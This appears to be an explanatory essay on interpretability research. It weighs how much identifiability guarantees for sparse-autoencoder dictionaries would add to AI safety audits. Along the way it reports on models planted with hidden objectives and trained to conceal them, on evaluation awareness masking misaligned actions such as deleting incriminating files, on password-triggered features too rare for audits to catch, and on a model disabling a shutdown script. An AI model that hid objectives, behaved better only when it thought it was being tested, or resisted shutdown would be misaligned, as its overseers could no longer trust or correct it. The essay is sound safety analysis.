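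They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might be running them. A place counted as a match only if swapping internal states between inputs had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was not significant beyond four tasks. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one.

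XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few inputs on which an explanation could fail. Large language models might leave less room for rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues say anyone who believes this should demonstrate it. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for a set of connections that could do this with everything else switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but GPT-2 got every answer right with either one.

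It is less clear that the intact model uses both sets. When Chen and colleagues removed either set from the full network, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, no better than guessing, even though more than nine tenths of the other set remained. The shared connections may be essential, or each set may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. The first explanation looks less likely, because fewer connections were common to all the sets as the search continued to 20 sets.

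Different circuits can also be minor variations on one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but those connections also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in six small models trained to use two separate rules. The variation between the Pythia circuits therefore looks more like a harmless ambiguity, similar to the order of atoms in a dictionary, than a conflict between explanations.

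Méloux and colleagues suggest that even conflicting explanations may be acceptable if they let us predict and control what a network does. Their circuit interpretations only had to fit the activations, so some would probably fail if we used them to predict the effect of changing a neuron. The 159 matches had already passed a test of that kind, so someone who wants to change the network's output could presumably use any of them.

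Removing a behaviour from a network is harder than producing it, which takes only one working circuit. To remove it, we have to disable every circuit that could produce it, including any that stay inactive until the others are removed. Earlier research on GPT-2 found components that did little in normal use but took over when the main ones were switched off.

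## What a guarantee would add to a safety audit

Safety auditors can find one problem more easily than they can rule out every problem, so the evidence they need depends on which of three claims they want to make. A lead is a reason to look further, such as a feature that seems to be about deception. A causal claim is that a feature makes the model behave in a certain way. An absence claim is that the model contains no dangerous feature. Evidence good enough for a lead can be almost useless for an absence claim, and the value of an identifiability guarantee varies just as much across the three claims.

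### Leads worth checking

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game to see whether people could find a hidden objective planted in a language model. The objective was related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the trainers did not intend. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

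The number of successful teams does not show how much SAEs or any other tool contributed. To measure that, we would have to repeat the game with different tools, but people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, as Bricken and colleagues had done with Marks's model.

They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. Further training taught them not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

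With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. In one of these, another language model wrote varied texts for the target model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. White-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse than the best black-box tools, and SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

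SAEs did help in one case. A model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation showed that scepticism only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with the chat interface and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the black-box tools.

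An identifiability guarantee would have added little here, because the features only had to suggest a good question. The evidence for the bias came from the model's answers and would be just as strong if a second SAE had no such features.

A guarantee would not have prevented some of the failures either. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE found a clearly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

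No white-box tool helped in auditing a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The SAE tool used activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably contained no sign that the user was an Anthropic researcher. Even a perfect dictionary can't reveal a feature that none of the auditor's prompts activate.

A guarantee could still save auditors some work by letting them reuse feature descriptions from one SAE to the next. But an auditor who mainly wants more leads can train several SAEs and check the leads from each.

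These results may underestimate white-box tools. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that results could differ on other models. The success of black-box tools may also depend on how readily the model reveals the behavior being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on medical models with planted biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These findings are a reason to keep developing white-box tools, but they do not show that the tools' features need to be unique.

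Developers already use features as leads for further investigation. In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried using SAE features to investigate the model's behaviour. It also tried attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, and activation oracles, language models that describe another model's activations in words.

### Causes and the evaluation-awareness case

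Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on testing that model, gives an example of a lead that became a causal claim. The model never misbehaved in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to, but in more than 80 percent of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If it behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, the results would underestimate the risk in real use.

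Anthropic found its leads by comparing the activity of SAE features in an early version of the model with their activity in the final one. On the 100 scenarios, the feature whose activity had increased most was one for "fake or suspicious content". The team then chose ten SAE features that might be related to evaluation awareness, along with four vectors that did not come from an SAE. They made one of these vectors by subtracting the model's activation for "The following is a real scenario" from its activation for "The following is a fictional scenario".

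They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors and ran the scenarios again. The model mentioned tests less often in every case. With most vectors, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Steering with the same strength away from ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase.

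In one scenario, the model refused to delete files that would have incriminated it, but deleted them after the team steered it away from one of the non-SAE vectors. The model had not mentioned a test when it refused, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it.

The effect varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crimes. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the original scenarios without any steering. Anthropic therefore concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the newer model's improvement.

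The experiment shows that these vectors affect behaviour, whether or not they belong to a unique dictionary. It is less certain that they represent evaluation awareness and nothing else. Anthropic considers the possibility that a vector mixes awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. Suppose that e and g are perpendicular directions of length one for these two things, and that the vector is

v = (e + g)/√2

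Subtracting 10v then removes about 7.1 units of each. The model might misbehave only because it has lost some of g, and then we would learn nothing from the result about the effect of recognising a test. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the sentences used to derive the vectors nor the examples that activate the features seem to be about ethics.

Identifying features up to order and scale could help here. If the dictionary had separate atoms for e and g, the team could steer away from either one alone. But the guarantee would require data in which e and g vary separately, including cases where the model thinks about ethics without suspecting a test, and cases where it recognises a test that has nothing to do with ethics. Such data may be hard to get from these tests. Anthropic suspects that the model keeps its ethical principles more firmly in mind once it recognises a test,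 so e and g may usually be active together.

Mueller and colleagues found that later layers can use one feature for several purposes, so even with separate atoms, the team would still have to measure what else changed.

The white-box evidence in more recent system cards is harder to interpret as causal. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive. This describes what the model represented during those actions but doesn't show whether the awareness made them more or less likely.

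In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) raises a similar problem with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A judge then scored how clearly these signs were connected to a choice the model made. The score was high enough to count as a connection in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

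But cheema argues that the card provides little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Making the features unique would not provide one, because the estimate requires evidence of what the model would have done without that awareness. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 address that question directly.

### Listing every feature

The most ambitious proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous, a strategy known as enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues suggested it in 2022 as the most promising way to show that a network won't do certain harmful things and to catch problems nobody has thought of. It was one of their main reasons for studying superposition, which makes features hard to list. Olah returned to the strategy in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the field's long-term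 aims.

Identifiability matters more in a safety audit than in finding leads or causes, because an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary could wrongly declare the model safe when an equally good dictionary has one. Even with a unique dictionary, an audit could miss the danger if the dictionary were incomplete, the data left out the dangerous case, or nobody recognised the dangerous feature.

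A unique dictionary can still be incomplete, and a dangerous feature could be in the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Some dangers, like the flattery in the earlier example, may also have no feature of their own. A model could help someone make a poison using ordinary features for chemicals, temperatures and quantities. Each feature on the list would be harmless by itself, so checking them one by one would not reveal the danger. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that enumerative safety relies on a strong version of the idea that networks are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue.

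None of the features that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training were related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic did not claim that its experiments were complete or that they ruled out deception. The system card describes them as "far from airtight".

### A feature too rare to learn

Suppose that a model has a feature that is active on one token in 10¹⁰, perhaps because only an unusual password triggers it. Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 5 × 10⁸ tokens. If we treat the tokens as independent, the probability that the feature is active at least once in that many tokens is

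1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, the SAE never encounters the feature, so it has no way of learning it.

Real tokens are not independent, which makes the problem worse. If the feature had the same overall frequency but was always active for ten tokens in a row, the probability of seeing it even once would be about 0.5 percent.

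The theorem of Nelson and colleagues also requires the feature to appear at least twice, because for each atom, some pair of inputs must share that atom and no other. If tokens are independent, the probability of seeing the feature at least twice is about 0.1 percent.

The theorem can still formally cover this feature, because it concerns unlimited data, in which anything with a positive probability eventually appears. But this gives no useful guarantee for an SAE trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. If the password never occurs in the data distribution, even unlimited data would not help, because the theorem's conclusions apply only to that distribution.

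A popular model might process 10¹² tokens in use, and the feature would be active about 100 times. An auditor would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ training tokens, 60 times as many as Nelson and colleagues used, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A single appearance would barely affect the SAE's average loss, and rare features vary more between training runs even when they appear many times.

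Auditors can make a feature less rare by writing prompts that should activate it. This works well for known dangers, such as requests for help with weapons, but it requires some idea of what to look for. If a feature activates only on a password the auditors don't know, they can write the right prompt only by luck.

### Recognising the dangerous feature

A guarantee about atoms and codes also doesn't establish what the atoms mean. One of the features in the Sonnet 4.5 system card is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million atoms. A language model wrote most of their descriptions. If even 1 percent of a million harmless features had descriptions that sounded dangerous, auditors would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate. Their investigation would also leave out any dangerous feature whose description sounded harmless.

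If a dangerous feature exists, the probability that an audit will catch it is the product of three probabilities:

P(the data contain it) × P(the dictionary then includes it) × P(the auditor then recognises it)

An identifiability guarantee can raise only the probability that the dictionary includes a dangerous feature. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has such a feature, and would recognise it 90 percent of the time if it were in the dictionary. Suppose also that a guarantee would raise the probability of including it from 50 to 100 percent. The table shows how likely a dangerous feature still is after the audit finds nothing.

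| Probability that the data contain the feature | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9.8 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 100 percent | 5.8 percent | 1.1 percent |

These invented numbers illustrate why a guarantee is much more useful when the data cover the dangerous cases. If coverage is poor, the audit should hardly change anyone's mind, whatever it finds. A guarantee could do harm if it gave people more confidence than the audit justifies. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

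### A guarantee against false alarms

Statisticians offer another kind of guarantee, which limits how many of the features an auditor reports are false alarms. If an auditor tested 32,768 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 1,640 would seem relevant by chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses model-X knockoffs (Candès et al., 2018) to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the selected features.

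It starts by creating an artificial partner, or knockoff, for each feature. The knockoffs imitate the features' correlations so closely that swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave their joint distribution unchanged. But the method generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no extra information about the answer. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features and the knockoffs together. For each feature j, the researcher calculates

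Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useful feature should usually beat its knockoff and have a large positive W. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose as to win, so the number of large negative values shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10 percent, the method selects every feature with W at or above the smallest threshold t for which

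(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 texts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 features tested, 129 passed a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio in the formula above 0.1.

The guarantee assumes that we know the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian distribution, which is a rough approximation because ordinary SAE features are never negative and many are usually zero. The true false discovery rate could therefore be higher than 10 percent.

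Even if the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average over many repetitions. Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report that at most 10 percent of the 129 discoveries are false, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any particular list. The method tests for association, which Enkhbayar acknowledges does not establish a causal role.

More importantly for a safety audit, the guarantee doesn't limit how many relevant features a method misses. A method that never selected anything would have a false discovery rate of zero. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75 percent of the tested features do not carry relevant information, but a feature can carry relevant information and still fail the test. The test may have used too few texts to detect a weak association, or two features may carry the same information. In the standard theory, a feature counts as irrelevant if it adds nothing once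 we know all the others, so if an SAE has two identical features for sentiment, both count as irrelevant.

Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activity, out of the SAE's 32,768, because the method needs more texts than features. Enkhbayar notes that this may miss rare but important features. A feature active on one token in 10¹⁰ would have been excluded. The method also needs labels for whatever the auditor is looking for, and nobody has labels for an unknown danger.

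Knockoffs and identifiability solve different problems. Knockoffs take an SAE as given and test which of its features are related to a label. They do not require the SAE's dictionary to be unique, and another SAE could produce a different list of features with the same guarantee.

### What an auditor could write

Suppose an auditor finds a suspicious feature, steers the model away from it, and then searches the rest of the dictionary for others. The table gives examples of what the auditor could add to a report if the assumptions behind each guarantee were known to hold.

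| Claim | With neither guarantee | Added by identifiability | Added by knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | "This feature was active, so we questioned the model about regulation." | "An ideal SAE trained on the same data would contain the same feature." | "We selected this list by a method whose expected share of false alarms is at most 10 percent." |
| Cause | "Steering away from this feature raised misaligned actions from 0 to 8 in 100." | "The direction is a single feature in the sense of our theorem, not a mixture." | Nothing |
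| Absence | "We found no other dangerous feature among those we examined." | "The dictionary includes every feature that meets our assumptions on these data." | Nothing |

The first column already contains most of what an auditor needs for leads and causes. In the absence row, identifiability lets the auditor make a much stronger statement, but not that "this model has no dangerous features". To conclude that, the auditor would also need evidence that the data cover every dangerous case, that every danger has its own feature and that the descriptions are right.

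Current safety reports are more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that monitoring "did not find any instances" of several problems, including long-term strategic deception. This is the result of a search, not a claim that the problems are absent. The card presents its white-box analyses in discussing how reliable the alignment assessment is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The argument combines experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained its current models, and the alignment assessment. It does not depend on a complete list of features. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

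An auditor can make a stronger claim that a danger is absent when the danger is narrower. For example, an auditor worried that a model favours one country in policy advice could collect thousands of policy questions, so that the data cover the danger much better. If the method had an identifiability guarantee and its assumptions held for those data, the lack of a matching feature would be real evidence that the model doesn't have this bias. But the auditor could also read the model's answers to the same questions and count how many are biased, without using a dictionary.

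## How much research effort each approach justifies

An auditor who can measure a danger directly doesn't need a theorem about dictionaries, so work on guarantees has to compete for researchers' time with methods that already do something useful. How much time it deserves depends on what people mean when they say that methods should be designed to carry guarantees. They could have any of four policies in mind:

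- **Mandatory theorems:** reviewers and auditors accept no decomposition method without a proof of identifiability.
- **A theory programme:** some researchers work on identifiability while everyone else carries on as before.
- **Cheap additions:** researchers add penalties and checks inspired by the theory to their existing methods, without proving anything.
- **Reporting:** researchers state how well their training runs agree and what their claims assume, and otherwise change nothing.

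### What each policy would cost

Requiring every method to have an identifiability theorem would hold back research the most. It would rule out ordinary SAEs, including the ones that gave Anthropic some of its leads about evaluation awareness, even though the steering experiments that followed did not need a unique dictionary. The requirement would also be easy to meet with a theorem that doesn't apply to anything built so far. For example, the theorem for the identifiable SAE only covers reconstruction errors far below those of real SAEs.

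The main expense of a theory programme is salaries, and it also takes researchers away from other work. The budget has to cover experiments as well as proofs, because the methods tested in the light tunnel had theorems and still failed on real images.

The additions that need little extra computing still have to be tested to see whether they help. For example, the penalty on overlapping atoms made training runs agree more on a vision model but less on Pythia-160M. Comparing a new SAE with a frozen one takes roughly one more training run, which is reasonable for someone proposing a new design but probably wasteful for someone who only wants a few leads.

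Stating assumptions costs almost nothing, but measuring agreement means training more than one SAE. Barez and colleagues say that combining several runs increases the computing cost, without giving a figure. We can work out roughly how much. Suppose it costs c to run the language model and collect its activations, and t to train one SAE on them. If r SAEs train side by side on the same activations, the total is

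c + rt

If c and t are equal, three SAEs require twice the resources of one. The drawback is that shared data probably make the atoms easier to match.

Comparing very large dictionaries is harder. Two dictionaries of 4,096 atoms have about 17 million pairs to compare, but two of a million atoms have 10¹². Storing a cosine for every pair, at four bytes each, would take four terabytes. Researchers could instead estimate the overall agreement by looking for matches for a random sample of atoms.

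Most research projects can afford the extra training runs. Barez and colleagues say that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that cover many layers at once, can take thousands of GPU-hours on a nine-billion-parameter model. If a run took 3,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $3 each, two more runs would cost $18,000, much less than employing a researcher for a year. That seems worth paying before making a safety claim that depends on particular features.

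Reporting what an audit covered takes even less effort. Barez and colleagues suggest writing, for example, that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component affects the output), rather than that none exists. This rule restricts what people claim but, unlike a mandatory theorem, lets them use any method.

### DeepMind's decision

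The strongest case for putting effort elsewhere comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Besides the disappointing probing results, Smith and colleagues cited other groups' negative results on steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They didn't think any single failure proved much, because the task might have suited SAEs badly. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods.

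Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs. Researchers had worked on them heavily in the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability, and a benefit that large can justify a great deal of work even if success is unlikely. Once that benefit seemed improbable, the remaining reason to work on SAEs was their use as a tool for exploring and debugging models. The team said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main flaws, and they wanted more research on why SAEs fail and how to train them with less compute. They did not say that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

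Someone who favours guarantees could argue instead that SAEs may have failed because nothing in their training made them find the right features, and that the field therefore needs more theory. The probing results are compatible with this, but there is little evidence so far that more theory solves the problem. The identifiable SAE gave more consistent results between runs but showed no clear gain on practical tests.

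Marks disagreed with the team about what the failures showed. When an ordinary linear probe beats an SAE at a task, he thinks we should conclude that the task needs interpretability less than we thought, not only that SAEs are bad at it. If so, a better dictionary would not help much either. He also doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than approximate interpretability. People who hoped to list every feature of a model would gain the most from a guarantee, and he thinks they also have the most reason to be disappointed in SAEs.

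AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further than DeepMind, arguing that years of mechanistic work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. That seems too strong, given what steering revealed about Sonnet 4.5. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more mechanistic interpretability a month after DeepMind's announcement and was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

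### Short timelines and simple methods

The DeepMind team has since argued for a broader shift towards proxy tasks. It thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could arrive fairly soon. Research that takes ten years to produce useful results might then come too late, while a better way to detect misuse or test a model could help with the next release.

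The team still sees a role for curiosity, but it advises researchers to set a fixed period for exploration and then look for a task on which their insight makes a difference. If they haven't found a suitable task by the deadline, the team recommends extending the project only once. The team itself tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after being asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first,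 it always complied.

Finding that explanation didn't require a dictionary, let alone a unique one. But the explanation may not hold for every model, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Simple methods may also stop being enough as models change. This is a reason to keep developing alternatives, but it doesn't show that they should carry identifiability guarantees.

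The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected research and that some of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagree about how much to do. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time, and it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are already trying. It thinks the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic than the average researcher is now. These views are compatible with a small theory programme.

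### The case for basic science

One reply is that researchers who choose projects by their expected impact will miss the biggest discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had worked out the theories. A rule that favours projects with a clear path to impact within ten years might have excluded their work.

This is a good reason not to put everyone on proxy tasks, but we can't use it to decide how many people to exempt. We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and we hear much less about people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. A defender of the pragmatic approach also replied that most progress comes from incremental work.

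The argument also fits identifiability a little awkwardly. Supporters of identifiability already have quite a clear goal, so we can estimate its benefits better than Newton could have estimated those of mechanics. They want a theorem with assumptions that real networks satisfy and a method that finds the unique answer. Unexpected discoveries are a bonus, but they could equally come from other basic research, such as studying how features form during training.

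Leo Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), makes a more specific case for trying to understand networks completely. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so knowing why a safety method works gives us a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it.

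Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. One of his proposed tests replaces a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations and checks whether the network's performance falls. Another checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually raise the standard.

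As evidence of progress, he compares a well-known circuit from 2022 with newer ones. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, while newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that Gao and his colleagues trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can explain an ordinary model so simply.

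Gao's tests don't require uniqueness either. If two sets of explanations predicted the activations equally well, both would pass. Ambitious research and research on guarantees therefore overlap less than they might seem to, and funding one does not automatically support the other. Gao allows that complete understanding may be impossible. One respondent to his essay argued that it is impossible, because no person could hold all of a large model's detail in mind, but still wanted the field to pursue most of these projects because they may carry over to very different AI systems.

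### Where researchers work now

To judge whether any of these approaches is neglected, we would want to know how many people work on each. The available estimates are rough and about a year old. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives figures in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one:

| Area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
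| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Matching networks to causal models | 10–30 |

On these figures, reverse-engineering had about two to seven times as many people as pragmatic interpretability. That fits the DeepMind team's impression that most of the field is not pragmatic. But the review lists lie detectors and methods for extracting hidden knowledge separately, and many people would call those pragmatic too. Counting them would raise the pragmatic total to 60 to 150 people.

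Arb Research says its reviewers are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same estimate and name the same ten people, so adding the figures together may double-count.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts by organisation instead. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, including 122 at organisations it classes as interpretability groups. This is fewer than the 150 to 300 that Arb Research assigns to reverse-engineering and sparse coding alone. One reason is that it gives each organisation a single label. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, while all 30 at Google DeepMind, including its interpretability team, fall under miscellaneous research. The analysis relied on team pages, LinkedIn and published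 work, and its author describes each final figure as an intuitive guess.

Neither source counts work on identifiability separately, so we can't tell from them whether it is neglected. They show only that interpretability as a whole is a small field, in which moving ten people would make a noticeable difference.

### Six ways to do interpretability

The survey by Barez and colleagues divides interpretability into six orientations and compares their strengths. The table shows some of its ratings.

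| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve proxy tasks related to safety | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand mechanisms completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
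| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Analyse models with automated tools | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are broad judgements, not measurements. The high rating for ambitious interpretability also seems to describe what complete understanding would offer if someone achieved it, whereas pragmatic researchers already have tools that we can test. A comparison of current methods would therefore favour the ambitious approach less.

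Identifiability fits best with the ambitious orientation, though it is not itself one of the six orientations. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious orientation for anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term, and the pragmatic one for immediate safety work. They don't propose how to divide researchers between the six, which they call an open, non-technical challenge. But they say anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability should first estimate how much the same resources would improve safety if used elsewhere.

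### A break-even example

We can attempt a simple version of that estimate for a theory programme. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the programme costs 10 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and that success would save V researcher-years of audit work. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected saving is pV, so the programme pays for itself only if

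p > 10/V

For an expected net gain, the programme needs more than a 10 percent chance of success if V is 100, and more than 1 percent if V is 1,000. If V is 10 or less, even certain success would produce no net gain.

The value of V depends mainly on audits that need to claim a danger is absent, since guarantees add little to leads and causal claims. We can write it as

V = N × s × y × a

where N is the number of such audits each year, s is the work saved in each, y is the number of years in which the results are useful, and a is the share of audits in which someone can check the theorem's assumptions. Suppose there are 20 such audits a year and a guarantee saves half a researcher-year in each. The programme takes four years, its results remain useful until year ten, and auditors can check the assumptions half the time. Then V is 20 × 0.5 × 6 × 0.5, or 30. The table changes one assumption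 at a time.

| Scenario | V | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30 | 33 percent |
| Results useful only until year five | 5 | Cannot break even |
| 5 absence audits a year | 7.5 | Cannot break even |
| 200 absence audits a year | 300 | 3.3 percent |
| Assumptions always checkable | 60 | 17 percent |
| Assumptions checkable in 5 percent of audits | 3 | Cannot break even |

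Timelines matter so much because the programme produces nothing for the first four years. Shortening the period from ten years to five reduces the useful years from six to one. Someone who expects current methods to become obsolete soon should therefore be much less interested in theory, unless the theory would also apply to whatever replaces them.

Theory needs a higher chance of success if the same people could do something more useful. If ten researcher-years of work on proxy tasks would save 20 elsewhere, theory has to save more than 20 on average, which raises the required chance from 33 to 67 percent. A failed programme might still produce useful checks. If these saved four researcher-years, the threshold in the original example would fall to 23 percent. If instead AI systems did most of the mathematics and the programme needed only two researcher-years, the threshold would be about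 7 percent, though people would still have to test the assumptions on real models.

Counting only audit work also leaves out the main reason for auditing, which is to catch dangerous models. Catching one could be worth far more than all the time saved, while a guarantee that gave auditors false confidence could do harm that outweighs the programme's entire cost. Both effects depend heavily on whether auditors can check the guarantee's assumptions.

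It would therefore make sense to study first whether auditors can check the assumptions. Suppose it is equally likely that they can do so in every audit or in none, and that one researcher-year is enough to find out which. If they can't, the programme stops. The expected effort falls from 10 researcher-years to 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5, while the expected saving is still 30p, where p is now the chance of success if the assumptions are checkable. The programme then needs only an 18 percent chance of success to break even, instead of 33 percent.
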